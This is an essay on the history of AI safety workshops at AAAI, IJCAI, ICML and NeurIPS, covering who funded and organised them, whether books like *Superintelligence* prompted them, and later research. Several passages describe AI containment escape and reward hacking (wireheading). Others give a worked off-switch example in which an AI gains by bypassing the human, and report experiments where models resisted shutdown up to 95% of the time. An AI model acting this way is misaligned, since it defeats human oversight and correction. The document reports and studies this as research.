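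The University of Oxford thanked FLI for extra funds that paid for bursaries at the 2016 IJCAI workshop for people who couldn't otherwise have come. One of the organisers, Michael Wooldridge, already had $125,000 from FLI to start work on a code of ethics for AI research. Five of the ten programme committee members also had FLI grants.

Steinhardt listed three sponsors for the NIPS workshop that December: Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge institute. Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $6,771 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. Dewey, who had helped run the FLI competition, handled that grant. Open Philanthropy gave $3,000 to a later ICLR workshop on security and safety.

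Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support* describes a $100,000 grant to FLI, which planned to spend about $20,000 in 2016 on sending researchers to machine learning conferences and to safety discussions it had helped to organise. Open Philanthropy expected to ask later whether the researchers' presence had affected discussions at these conferences. This was a sensible question, because paying for travel could bring more safety researchers to a conference without changing other attendees' views.

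### Three weeks in Berkeley

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute brought many of these people together just before ICML in 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* ran from 27 May to 17 June at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Attendance and meals were free, and MIRI paid for some visitors' hotels and travel. The series had talks midweek and small working groups at weekends, on transparency, robustness, how to specify preferences, and how agents interact.

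MIRI said the programme ended "the day before ICML". The *Call for Submissions to Workshop on Computational Biology at ICML 2016* gives the conference dates as 19 to 24 June, so the gap was two days. MIRI didn't explain the timing, but it would have allowed a visitor from Europe or Australia to attend both on one trip to the United States.

The colloquium can't have produced many papers for the ICML safety workshop, because submissions were due on 1 May. It was more useful for trying out ideas and meeting people. Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers on the ICML team, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, took part. Francesca Rossi gave a talk called *Moral Preferences* and another with the same title at IJCAI a month later. Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game six months before it appeared as a poster at NIPS.

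Other talks were further from ICML's usual subjects. Jim Babcock spoke about containment, one of the research topics that Shane Legg had proposed in Montreal. An advanced system might tamper with its test environment to reach the internet or alter the results, so researchers would have to secure that environment before testing the system.

Tom Everitt discussed wireheading, a form of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with whatever measures its reward. He proposed an agent that treats the reward as evidence about what it should value. A restriction on the agent's actions, which depends on its own beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead without requiring the designers to list every way of doing so in advance.

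Critch considered two programs that can read each other's code and must choose whether to cooperate. Each would gain by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do badly if both cheat. In an earlier solution, a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This is safe but fragile, because changing a single character makes two otherwise identical programs cheat each other. Critch presented a less fragile rule, based on what each program can prove about the other with limited computation.

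FLI's grants strongly influenced the programme. Seven of the 17 colloquium speakers had led an FLI-funded project, and MIRI listed the titles of six FLI-funded projects among the topics.

### Did the network make safety look more popular than it was?

The same few people kept the four ICML and NIPS workshops of 2016 and 2017 going, so the workshops were closer to one project than to four separate signs of interest. Counting meetings would therefore probably overestimate how many separate groups cared about AI safety. Sponsors such as CSER also wanted to change the field, whereas a company that sponsors a workshop to meet possible recruits has no particular reason to do so.

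The same network also produced much of the publicity. The Future of Life Institute published Krakovna's report on the safety work at NIPS 2016 and Conn's accounts of the Montreal and Phoenix meetings, and both writers had reason to notice signs of success.

FLI also claimed too much credit. Its annual report lists the first AAAI ethics workshop among the results of its Puerto Rico conference, open letters and grants, and dates the workshop to spring 2015. The workshop took place on 25 January, a few weeks after the conference and five months before FLI announced any grants. MIRI had released its paper for the workshop the previous October, so people were organising at least one of these meetings before Musk donated the money.

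Outside sponsorship and repeat organisers were normal. Sponsors of the December 2017 Black in AI workshop included Facebook, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. Their money made the workshop free to attend and helped pay for travel. Michael Osborne had organised three NIPS workshops on statistical methods before the 2015 symposium. A team that has run a successful workshop knows how to write the next proposal, and IJCAI considered past attendance when it judged proposals.

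The conferences also had to accept each workshop. For its 2016 meeting, ICML set a 12 February deadline for proposals and promised decisions by 18 March, and Steinhardt's call for papers went out on 5 April. This review was a real but limited check, because workshop chairs judged whether a workshop would be worthwhile for enough attendees and had no reason to object if the same team had organised a similar one at another conference.

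FLI received requests for $105 million, about 16 times what it awarded, although this isn't clear evidence of wide interest in AI safety. Many researchers were evidently willing to work on it if someone paid them, but FLI's warning about relabelled projects suggests that it expected some to care more about the money. The applicants were not a fringe group, and they included well-established researchers. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, named the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, Dietterich and Rossi, among the winners. However, praise for the programme from people it funded is somewhat less reliable because they benefited from it.

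The argument that these meetings made AI safety look more popular than it was is strongest up to 2017 and weaker after that. None of the eight people on the 2019 AISafety committee had organised any of the other seven meetings in the table or led a 2015 FLI grant. They came from universities in Britain, Spain, Singapore and Hong Kong, a French government research body, Thales and FLI. The older network was still involved through Mallah's place on the committee and CSER's sponsorship, but by then it was working with safety engineers who had their own reasons to take part.

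## Did the risk books prompt the workshops?

Of the five risk books, only *Superintelligence* is likely to have prompted any of the meetings. It probably helped bring about the 2015 NIPS symposium and may have influenced later workshops indirectly. It can't have prompted the first AAAI ethics workshop, because workshop proposals were due before the book came out. There is no good evidence that any of the four later books led to a workshop, and in many cases the dates rule it out.

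### The authors at the conferences

| Date | Book or appearance | Kind of appearance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | |
| 25 January 2015 | Tegmark at AAAI, Austin | Contributed workshop paper |
| 10 December 2015 | Bostrom at NIPS, Montreal | Invited symposium talk, and a panel |
| 13 February 2016 | Russell at AAAI, Phoenix | Scheduled for a short workshop talk |
| 4 February 2017 | Russell at AAAI, San Francisco | Workshop panel, and a talk with two co-authors |
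| August 2017 | *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | |
| 18 July 2018 | Tegmark at IJCAI, Stockholm | Keynote |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* (Russell) | |
| 12 February 2020 | Russell at AAAI, New York | Keynote |
| March 2020 | *The Precipice* (Ord) | |
| October 2020 | *The Alignment Problem* (Christian) | |

Tegmark and Russell both took part in the workshops well before their books on AI risk came out. Tegmark's paper, which dblp lists among those from the Austin workshop, came 31 months before *Life 3.0*. Russell was on the San Francisco panel 32 months before *Human Compatible*. Of the three, only Bostrom had already published his book when he first took part.

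Tegmark and Russell each gave a keynote within a year of publishing his book. IJCAI named *Life 3.0* in its biography of Tegmark, who spoke about "intelligible" and "beneficial" intelligence. According to *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), an attendee's notes, Tegmark argued that people have a better chance of steering AI if they understand how it works. He also talked about the safety research that Elon Musk had funded.

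In the abstract for his keynote, *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, Russell argued that the danger was real and that its technical side was solvable if researchers redefined AI around "provable benefit to humans". AAAI published the abstract with a biography that named *Human Compatible*. To explain the problem, Russell said in an interview the same day that the only reason a chess program never tries to bribe the referee or hypnotise its opponent is that it isn't clever enough to think of it (Carnegie Council, 2020). He also gave a plenary talk with the same title as the keynote at ECAI, the European AI conference, according to Underline's *Stuart Russell*.

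*Life 3.0* may well have helped Tegmark, a physicist, get invited to give a keynote. Russell hardly needed such help, since he had co-written the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,400 universities used. Even if a book helped its author get a keynote, that doesn't mean it led anyone else to organise a workshop.

Neither Ord nor Christian is known to have spoken at any of the four conferences in these years. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and runs a podcast, later said in introducing Ord that his book "made quite a big splash back in 2020". Christian spoke about *The Alignment Problem* to other audiences. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Brian Christian* (2021) reports that he gave a keynote in November 2021 at a meeting of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

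### Comparing the books with the proposal deadlines

A book can only have prompted a workshop if the organisers could have known about it when they proposed the workshop. The date to compare with publication is therefore the proposal deadline, which was usually four to nine months before the meeting.

| Conference | Proposals due | Workshop date | Newest risk book at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
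| AAAI 2015 | 1 June 2014 | 25 January 2015 | None |
| IJCAI 2015 | 15 November 2014 | 25–27 July 2015 (no safety workshop known) | *Superintelligence* |
| ICML 2016 | 12 February 2016 | 23 June 2016 | *Superintelligence* |
| ICML 2017 | 24 March 2017 | August 2017 | *Superintelligence* |
| NIPS 2017 | 17 July 2017 | 9 December 2017 | *Superintelligence* |

The dates in the first row show that *Superintelligence* did not prompt the Austin workshop. Wong (2014), in *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for proposals by 1 June and promised decisions by 1 July, and the book came out in July. Conferences do sometimes extend their deadlines, as ICML did by a week in 2017, but AAAI would have had to extend this one by at least a month, past the date for its own decisions.

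The organisers could have come across Bostrom's argument before the book came out, since he had published part of it in 2012. If they did, the argument might deserve some credit for the workshop, but the book and its publicity would not.

Wong's call suggests another reason someone might have proposed an ethics workshop that year. Under the heading "Innovations", the chairs particularly encouraged workshops that brought in organisers or participants from outside AI, and an ethics workshop was an obvious way to do this.

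*Superintelligence* could still have affected the papers, which were due on 14 October, three months after it came out. The MIRI paper on corrigibility borrowed two terms from the book. But by MIRI's account, the paper described a new problem in "Friendly AI research", which its staff had been working on for years. The book probably gave the authors in Austin some vocabulary and a larger audience, but most of them didn't get their subject from it.

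*Life 3.0* probably didn't prompt the *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* workshop either. The book came out in August 2017, about four months before the workshop, but workshop proposals had been due on 17 July (NIPS, 2017). Proposals for that year's ICML workshop had been due even earlier, in March.

In the same call, the NIPS chairs said they were "particularly keen" to have symposia on how machine learning and AI would affect society. That would have encouraged people to propose such meetings whether or not they had read any of the books.

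For the Montreal symposium, the timing fits *Superintelligence* much better. The seventeen months between the book and Bostrom's talk probably don't indicate a slow response. If NIPS proposals were due about five months ahead, as they were in 2017, those for December 2014 were due at about the time the book came out. That would make December 2015 the first NIPS at which anyone could realistically have organised a meeting in response.

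IJCAI's July 2015 meeting was an earlier opportunity to hold a safety workshop. It accepted proposals until 15 November 2014 (IJCAI, 2014), so anyone who had read *Superintelligence* that summer had about four months to write one. No safety workshop is known to have taken place there. This is only weak evidence against the book having directly prompted workshops, since IJCAI may have turned down a proposal.

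The proposal deadlines for the 2018 to 2020 meetings are estimates. If AAAI still wanted proposals about eight months ahead, they were due in about June 2018 for the first SafeAI and about June 2019 for the second. IJCAI's deadline for 2017 was nearly nine months before the meeting, and the same interval would put the deadline for the 2019 AISafety workshop in late 2018. The NeurIPS deadlines were probably in July 2019 and July 2020.

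On these estimates, *Human Compatible* came out too late to have prompted any of the 2019 meetings or SafeAI 2020. It could have prompted only the second AISafety and *Cooperative AI*. AISafety's organisers were continuing an existing series, so they didn't need a new prompt, and they were probably writing their proposal at about the time the book appeared. *The Precipice* could have prompted only *Cooperative AI*, which had a different subject. *The Alignment Problem* came out too late to have prompted any of the meetings.

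*Life 3.0* came out early enough to have influenced most of the workshops from 2018 onwards, and Tegmark was connected to some of them through Richard Mallah, who co-organised SafeAI and AISafety. Mallah worked for FLI, of which Tegmark was president. But Mallah had been helping to organise such meetings since 2015, two years before the book was published. Tegmark's institute clearly had some influence on the workshops, but there is no sign that his book added to it.

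### Was the subject already there?

Both groups that met in Austin had been working on their subjects for at least ten years. AAAI hosted a symposium on machine ethics in November 2005, in its separate series of autumn meetings. Michael and Susan Anderson, who helped organise it, later presented papers in Austin in 2015 and at the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* in 2017. For them, the workshop continued work they had started nine years before *Superintelligence*.

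The people worried about superintelligence had started work earlier. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the idea that a machine could design ever better machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, and the more formal work to 2000, when the institute that became MIRI was founded. Bostrom's institute at Oxford followed in 2005. Burden treats *Superintelligence* as the culmination of this period because it collected arguments that Bostrom and others had already made.

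AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, had also set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. It met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Most of its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but they still wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do. Horvitz thought that computer scientists had to respond to popular fears of machines running amok. The NIPS organisers gave much the same reason six years later.

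Earlier popular books had helped to spread those fears. Ray Kurzweil and the astronomer Martin Rees both wrote about the singularity in such books in the decade before *Superintelligence*. Kurzweil, who is more optimistic than Bostrom, predicted that it would come in 2045, and Rees compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture. No series of safety workshops at ICML or NIPS is known to have followed. If those books had no such effect, either *Superintelligence* was unusually persuasive or something else had changed by 2014.

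Public alarm was also growing before the book appeared. In the spring of 2014, about a month before the AAAI deadline, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Unlike the book, the article came out early enough to have prompted the Austin workshop, though nobody is known to have credited it with doing so.

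All this casts more doubt on whether *Superintelligence* prompted the workshops at AAAI than at the machine learning conferences. AAAI had already had ten years of related meetings, while the first ICML and NIPS meetings listed here came after the book.

### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's money

FLI held its Puerto Rico conference in early January 2015 and published an open letter on keeping AI robust and beneficial later that month. Thousands of people signed the letter, including many AI researchers. It came with a list of research questions about how to verify that a system works as designed, secure it against attack and keep it under human control, as well as questions about law, ethics and jobs.

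These events came too late to prompt the Austin workshop but in time for all the others. They also explain the wording of some calls better than the book does. Jacob Steinhardt's team used the letter's phrase when they said they wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", and MIRI used it again in the title of its 2016 colloquium. The themes of the ICML workshop, such as robustness and monitoring, were closer to the letter's research questions than to anything distinctive in Bostrom's book.

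A letter alone is a rather weak cause, because signing one takes far less effort than organising a workshop. Signatures may lead to little further action, as happened with another letter, against autonomous weapons. Russell told the Carnegie Council that the vast majority of leading AI researchers had signed it, but he and others had tried for years without success to get AAAI to adopt a position on such weapons.

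Puerto Rico was different because money followed it. Musk's donation paid for research by four of the six people who organised the first ICML workshop, which is the best explanation of how that group came to be working on safety in early 2016.

The book may partly explain the money, though. Musk had read *Superintelligence*, which may have alarmed him, and he paid for the grants that supported the people who then organised workshops. Conn listed the book's growing popularity first among the changes of 2015, ahead of the Puerto Rico conference, the two letters and the donation. She was writing for FLI, which had more reason to stress its own conference than somebody else's book.

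But every step in that chain is uncertain. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the book came out, and in June 2014 he told CNBC that he did so partly to keep an eye on a technology that could be dangerous, so he might have given FLI the money even without the book. Several of the grantees were already studying reliability and might have organised a workshop without FLI's help.

Even if each step is likely, the whole chain may not be. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Musk would not have paid for the grants without the book, a 70% chance that the organisers would not have taken up safety without the grants, and a 70% chance that nobody else would have proposed such a workshop in their place. If these are independent, the chance that the workshop depended on the book in this way is

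$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

The numbers are invented, but lower ones would be easy to defend and would make the result even smaller. The claim that the book led to the ICML workshops through Musk's money is therefore plausible but far from established.

### How much was due to deep learning?

Deep learning was a more general cause than any of these. Neural networks had existed for decades, but from 2012 faster hardware allowed researchers to build much larger ones that could soon recognise images and play Atari games. When the Carnegie Council's interviewer asked whether the technology or a change in society explained the surge of papers and discussion at AAAI, Russell answered that it was "primarily the technology".

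Russell had published a risk book four months earlier, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect of such books. But he was talking about interest in AI as a whole. Deep learning could easily explain why AAAI had many more submissions without explaining why some of them were about safety.

Practical problems with machine learning also explain much of the safety work. An image classifier that mistakes one sign for another is a concern regardless of superintelligence, especially if a company wants to put it in a car. Researchers had found adversarial examples before *Superintelligence* came out. The workshops on uncertainty, security and safety engineering in 2018 and 2019 mostly grew out of problems like these, and they would probably have taken place in some form even if Bostrom had never written the book.

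The number of meetings also fits this explanation. Safety meetings did not multiply faster than the conferences that hosted them, as they should have if the books had been the main cause.

But deep learning is a poor explanation for other parts of the programme. The corrigibility paper was about idealised agents that maximise utility, and it would have made as much sense in 2005. In Montreal, two of the three panels were about human-level AI and what might come after it. The success of image classifiers doesn't by itself lead people to discuss human-level AI, and most of the researchers who built them thought the subject was premature. Somebody had to raise it, and in 2014 and 2015 Bostrom and his famous readers were doing so more loudly than anyone else.

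Burden considers the book and deep learning together as causes, but is not quite consistent about the book. Burden writes in one place that its publicity "may have contributed" to the growth of research and funding, and in another that attention to the book and to deep learning "served as a rallying cry" for that research and funding. The more cautious claim is easier to defend. The two causes probably also strengthened each other, since readers who kept hearing that machines had become more capable were more interested in a book about very capable machines.

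### What the organisers and authors said

The evidence that a risk book prompted a meeting is most direct for *Superintelligence* and the Montreal symposium. At the NIPS banquet in December 2014, Lawrence and others agreed to join the public debate that Musk had helped to start after reading the book. Many people who came to the symposium a year later shared their view, and Bostrom was among the invited speakers.

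The researchers at the banquet were reacting to Musk and the newspapers, and nothing suggests they had been discussing Bostrom's arguments. The symposium's organisers didn't list superintelligence among its main subjects. Bostrom's book mattered here mainly because of who read it and what they then said in public.

Some organisers were also reacting against the risk books. Yann LeCun, who thought intelligent machines would lack dangerous drives, organised a meeting on the future of AI with colleagues at New York University. Tegmark (2016) reported in *The Future of AI* that it took place in January 2016, a month after the Montreal conference, and that the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, and Horvitz. Murray Shanahan told the meeting that the media and the public were wrong to think either that human-level AI was only a couple of years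 away, or that it would never come or was too distant to matter.

A book can prompt a meeting by provoking disagreement as well as by persuading people. Toby Walsh's talks on why the singularity may never happen were replies to a claim that Bostrom had made better known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented its practical approach as an alternative to talk of superintelligence, which it treated as too speculative. Without such talk, there would have been less reason to explain how the approach was different. This kind of influence is real but hard to measure, because people seldom credit a book they disagree with.

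The organisers of the other meetings explained their reasons more vaguely. The organisers of the 2017 AAAI workshop mentioned only "an increasing appetite within and outside AI" for such discussions. The 2016 IJCAI workshop's organisers were responding to public warnings about AI, but didn't name a book. Koenig and colleagues described the Austin workshop as one of several events at AAAI 2015 on AI and society, and thought the discussions there about the future of AI were timely because of recent press coverage. *Superintelligence* was only part of that coverage.

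Citations in papers are even weaker evidence that the books prompted the workshops. An author who cites *Superintelligence* has usually read it, but may already have been working on the subject for years, as the MIRI authors had. In his 2019 SafeAI talk, Peter Eckersley credited Bostrom and Tegmark with the worry that machines might try to take power from people. This suggests that they influenced his paper, but it doesn't explain why the workshop was held.

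### From the meetings to the books

Influence in the other direction is clearest for *The Alignment Problem*. In a podcast interview, *#92* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian said he began working on the book full-time in the summer and autumn of 2016. *Superintelligence* had already been "pulling the fire alarm" about long-term risks, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* was doing the same for the harm that algorithms were already causing. Christian wanted to write about what researchers were doing in response.

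Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, quotes Christian as saying that the book was based on four years of research, which also puts the start of that research in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first two *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshops date from the same year.

Christian started with a hunch that work on long-term safety and work on fairness were parts of the same project, since both tried to make machine learning systems do what people wanted. A six-parameter program that recommends whether to grant parole can fail to do that, as can a language model with 100 billion parameters. About half of the people Christian talked to agreed with him, including Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems*. The workshop organizers were also trying to bring safety and fairness researchers together.

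In the interview Christian also said that people who mentioned at NeurIPS in 2016 that they worked on safety got a "perplexed reaction", but that by 2017 there was a day-long workshop on the subject and working on it had become normal. He found this change exhilarating. His account is somewhat simplified, since the conference had already hosted a safety workshop in 2016, but it shows that he was following the workshops while he wrote and saw them as a sign that the field was changing.

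He may have read too much into them. The abstract of his May 2021 talk, in the University of Vermont's *The Alignment Problem*, says that in five years safety and ethics have moved from the margins of machine learning to become "arguably its most central concerns." That may be defensible if safety and ethics together include all the work on fairness, but it is hard to reconcile with the size of the safety workshops, or with Russell's remark in his 2020 abstract that some of the mainstream AI community still dismissed the long-term problem.

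Some of the research Christian discussed with Wiblin had also featured at the meetings, such as the agent that learned to do a backflip, which Ian Goodfellow had mentioned in Long Beach. Christian also explained inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an organiser of the Long Beach workshop, had developed with Russell and others. Christian could have learned about both from the papers or the researchers themselves, so he didn't necessarily find them at the workshops.

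Russell's book came more directly out of his own research. One of the main examples in *Human Compatible* is the off-switch game, which Russell and his co-authors had already presented at the workshops in Barcelona and San Francisco, where they could hear objections to it. But Russell had been studying since the 1990s how machines could infer people's goals, and he would probably have written much the same book without the workshops.

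*Life 3.0* owes something to the 2015 AAAI workshop in Austin, but more to FLI's Puerto Rico conference. The workshop mainly gave Tegmark an early outlet for one of the book's arguments. His paper there addressed the problem of defining a machine's goal in physical terms, and he returned to it in the book. The epilogue describes how he and others founded FLI and organised the Puerto Rico conference.

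*The Precipice* has no comparable link to the workshops. Most of Ord's book is about other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and he could draw on the work of Bostrom and other colleagues at Oxford for the part about AI.

Computer scientists read at least one of the later books. Christian told Wiblin that he meant *The Alignment Problem* to explain the field to the general public, but that people in computer science and data science were among its most enthusiastic readers. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, named it as one of the five books that inspired him in 2021.

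## What became of the workshops and their papers after 2020?

SafeAI and AISafety both seem to have ended by 2025, but by then AAAI had added an alignment track to its main conference. Researchers still work on corrigibility and off switches, two ideas first presented at the workshops. Quantilizers have drawn less interest, and Google DeepMind doesn't expect their benefits to outweigh their drawbacks.

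### The last meetings of SafeAI and AISafety

The last SafeAI on record took place in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* (2023) lists eight editors, so the series probably didn't end for lack of organisers. In October 2024 the series' website, SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still showed that meeting's call for papers.

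AISafety lasted a little longer. It merged with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning in 2023 and met under its own name in Jeju, South Korea, on 4 August 2024. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 submissions and eight accepted papers, compared with 20 papers in 2019. By the rule used for the earlier workshops, none of the eight titles concerns advanced AI. They cover subjects such as self-driving cars, noisy data and telling machine-written text from human writing.

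AISafety is missing from the workshop lists of IJCAI (2025) and IJCAI (2026). The 2025 list skips several numbers, so it may be incomplete, but the 2026 list skips only one. Competition from other workshops may be part of the reason. In 2026 IJCAI hosted workshops on safe AI agents, robust generative AI, AI-generated content, safe robots and "value engineering", and a paper that once suited AISafety could now go to any of these.

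AIES outlasted both and became an annual conference. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 583 papers there between 2020 and 2025.

### Safety workshops in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS hosted a workshop called ML Safety in 2022. The next year Mantas Mazeika and David Krueger, who had co-organised *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, held informal meet-ups at NeurIPS and ICML. *ML Safety Social* reports more than 200 people at the first and more than 150 at the second. These figures are clearer than most from earlier years because the hosts specified that they meant people present at the same time. Neither event had papers, so the figures show interest in meeting other safety researchers, not how many people had work to present.

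In 2024, ICML hosted a workshop on "the next generation of AI safety". By 2026, each conference had several safety workshops, mostly on narrower subjects.

| Conference | Workshops in total | Some of those on safety and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2025 | 49 | Datasets and evaluators for AI safety |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | Pluralistic alignment; technical AI governance; safety and security of agents; failures of agents; mechanistic interpretability |
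| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | Safety and security of agents; verifying agents; language model security; trustworthy evaluation; child safety |

*Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, gives the AAAI total. MLCommons, whose president spoke about standard safety tests at the AAAI safety workshop, published an account of the workshop.

Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that at least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or booking travel. ICML accepted 44 of 247 proposals, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454. Because about four in five proposals were rejected, a place on the programme now means somewhat more than it would if the chairs rejected few.

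Other safety meetings take place alongside the conferences and don't need the chairs' approval. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs a series called the Alignment Workshop, often in the same city as a machine learning conference in the days before it starts. According to FAR.AI's *Past Events*, 80 people came to the first, in San Francisco in February 2023. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) lists Stuart Russell and Jan Leike as speakers at the workshop before ICML and reports 129 participants. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* reports more than 300 participants at the workshop before NeurIPS.

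### AAAI's alignment track

The bigger change was in AAAI's main programme, which added a special track on alignment for the 2025 conference. The track had the same submission procedure as other technical papers. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* says the organisers wanted to put these problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". A paper in the track is a conference paper, which deals with the difficulty that made safety a risky subject for a doctorate in 2015.

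AAAI (2025) lists 66 papers in the track's first year, and AAAI (2026) lists 106 in its second. The track is still a small part of the conference. AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main technical track. Some of the 106 papers have little obvious connection with alignment, such as one that tests how well language models write Chinese essays and another about diagnosing skin cancer.

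The first two calls for papers listed superintelligence as a topic. In the call for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) replaced it with "recursive self-improvement and automated AI research" and asked how people could oversee AI systems that do safety research themselves. Toby Walsh and the audience had argued about self-improving machines in Phoenix. Walsh had edited the papers from the Austin workshop, and he was one of the three editors of the AAAI (2025) proceedings that included the new track.

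Other conferences publish safety papers in their general programmes. Across 12 conferences, including ICML and NeurIPS, Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers that used terms from safety research but none from ethics research. These papers made up just under 3% of everything those conferences published.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues listed five properties that an agent with a shutdown button should have, but could not find a utility function that gave it all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that achieves four of them. An extension addresses the fifth, which is that any agents the first agent builds must also obey. The earlier attempt failed on this property in the building-site example. The 2025 method relies on the AI's own predictions of value, whereas a related method relies on a human's.

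Researchers can now also test real systems. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on turning records of AI behaviour into shutdown tests, still cites the 2015 workshop paper. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

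The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that this shows much about catastrophes. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, and researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to allow the shutdown. Thorstad also finds a gap in the older theoretical argument. Staying switched on may help an agent with one of its goals, but the agent may have others, such as respecting people's wishes. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals, so an agent with those goals would have a reason to let people prevent it.

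The second point is a good objection to the claim that nearly any capable agent would resist shutdown. But it helps only if designers succeed in giving the agent those other goals. Soares and colleagues worried about designers who try this and make a mistake, as with the agent that drugs people to make them satisfied.

Thorstad also argues that the technical fixes make models perform worse, so developers should first find out how serious the problem is. The term "corrigibility" is now common in the field, and it is one of the keywords authors can choose for AAAI's track.

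### Quantilizers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes quantilizers but does not recommend them, on the grounds that they restrict an agent's planning on every task and so reduce its performance on all of them. In the earlier trading example, the quantilizer would choose the most profitable plan only one time in 100, even on a day when no plan could crash the market.

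The idea of limiting how hard a system optimises has lasted better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an agent that maximises an imperfect measure of what people want. If the agent is capable enough, it causes a catastrophe unless its designers can supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But an agent that stays close to a fixed starting distribution over ways of acting can still improve on present performance.

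An invented example shows how this can happen. Say that half of an agent's possible plans score 0 and are worth nothing, and nearly all the rest score 1 and are worth 10. One plan in a million scores 2 but is a disaster worth −10,000. A common way to make an agent favour high scores without abandoning its starting distribution is to multiply each plan's usual probability by

$$e^{\lambda s}$$

and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $s$ is the plan's score and $\lambda$ is how hard the agent optimises.

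| $\lambda$ | Chance of disaster | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 26,000 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,200 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 87% | −8,700 |

Some optimisation nearly doubles the average value, but at $\lambda = 6$ the agent already does worse than with no optimisation. Designers can't tell which setting is right unless they know how common and how bad the disasters are.

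### Off switches

The original off-switch game assumed that the human knew everything the robot knew. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote and AAAI published in its alignment track, drops this assumption. Its main example is about deleting files. Only the human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two versions its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

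| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks first. On version 1.0 the human expects an average of −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 the human expects +2 and agrees. The overall average is 1.

The pair do better if the AI runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. The human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average becomes

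$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = 1.75$$

An AI can have a reason to bypass the off switch even when it is helping a perfectly rational human and has exactly the same goals as that human.

If the AI can tell the human everything it knows, it can say which code it has. The human can then allow only the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2 and leaves the AI no reason to act alone. If the AI can pass on only part of what it knows, communication can make it defer less often. It can also defer less often if the human becomes better informed or the AI becomes less informed.

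*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on this version of the game. It lets the AI send messages, so that truthfulness can be defined, and shows that a small set of utilities is enough to make the AI corrigible in a single-step game. It considers other agents the AI might create only in the multi-step versions.

### Where some of the organisers went

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, is the clearest example of someone moving from the workshops to the main programme, and has been a chair of AAAI's alignment track every year since it began.

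At least nine of the ten organisers of AISafety in 2024 had helped run SafeAI or AISafety before. Among them, Richard Mallah was at the Future of Life Institute and José Hernández-Orallo at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Huáscar Espinoza had moved to Chips JU, a European partnership that funds work on computer chips. Anca Dragan, who spoke at several of the workshops, directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is a professor at Berkeley.

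### Did separate meetings split safety from ethics?

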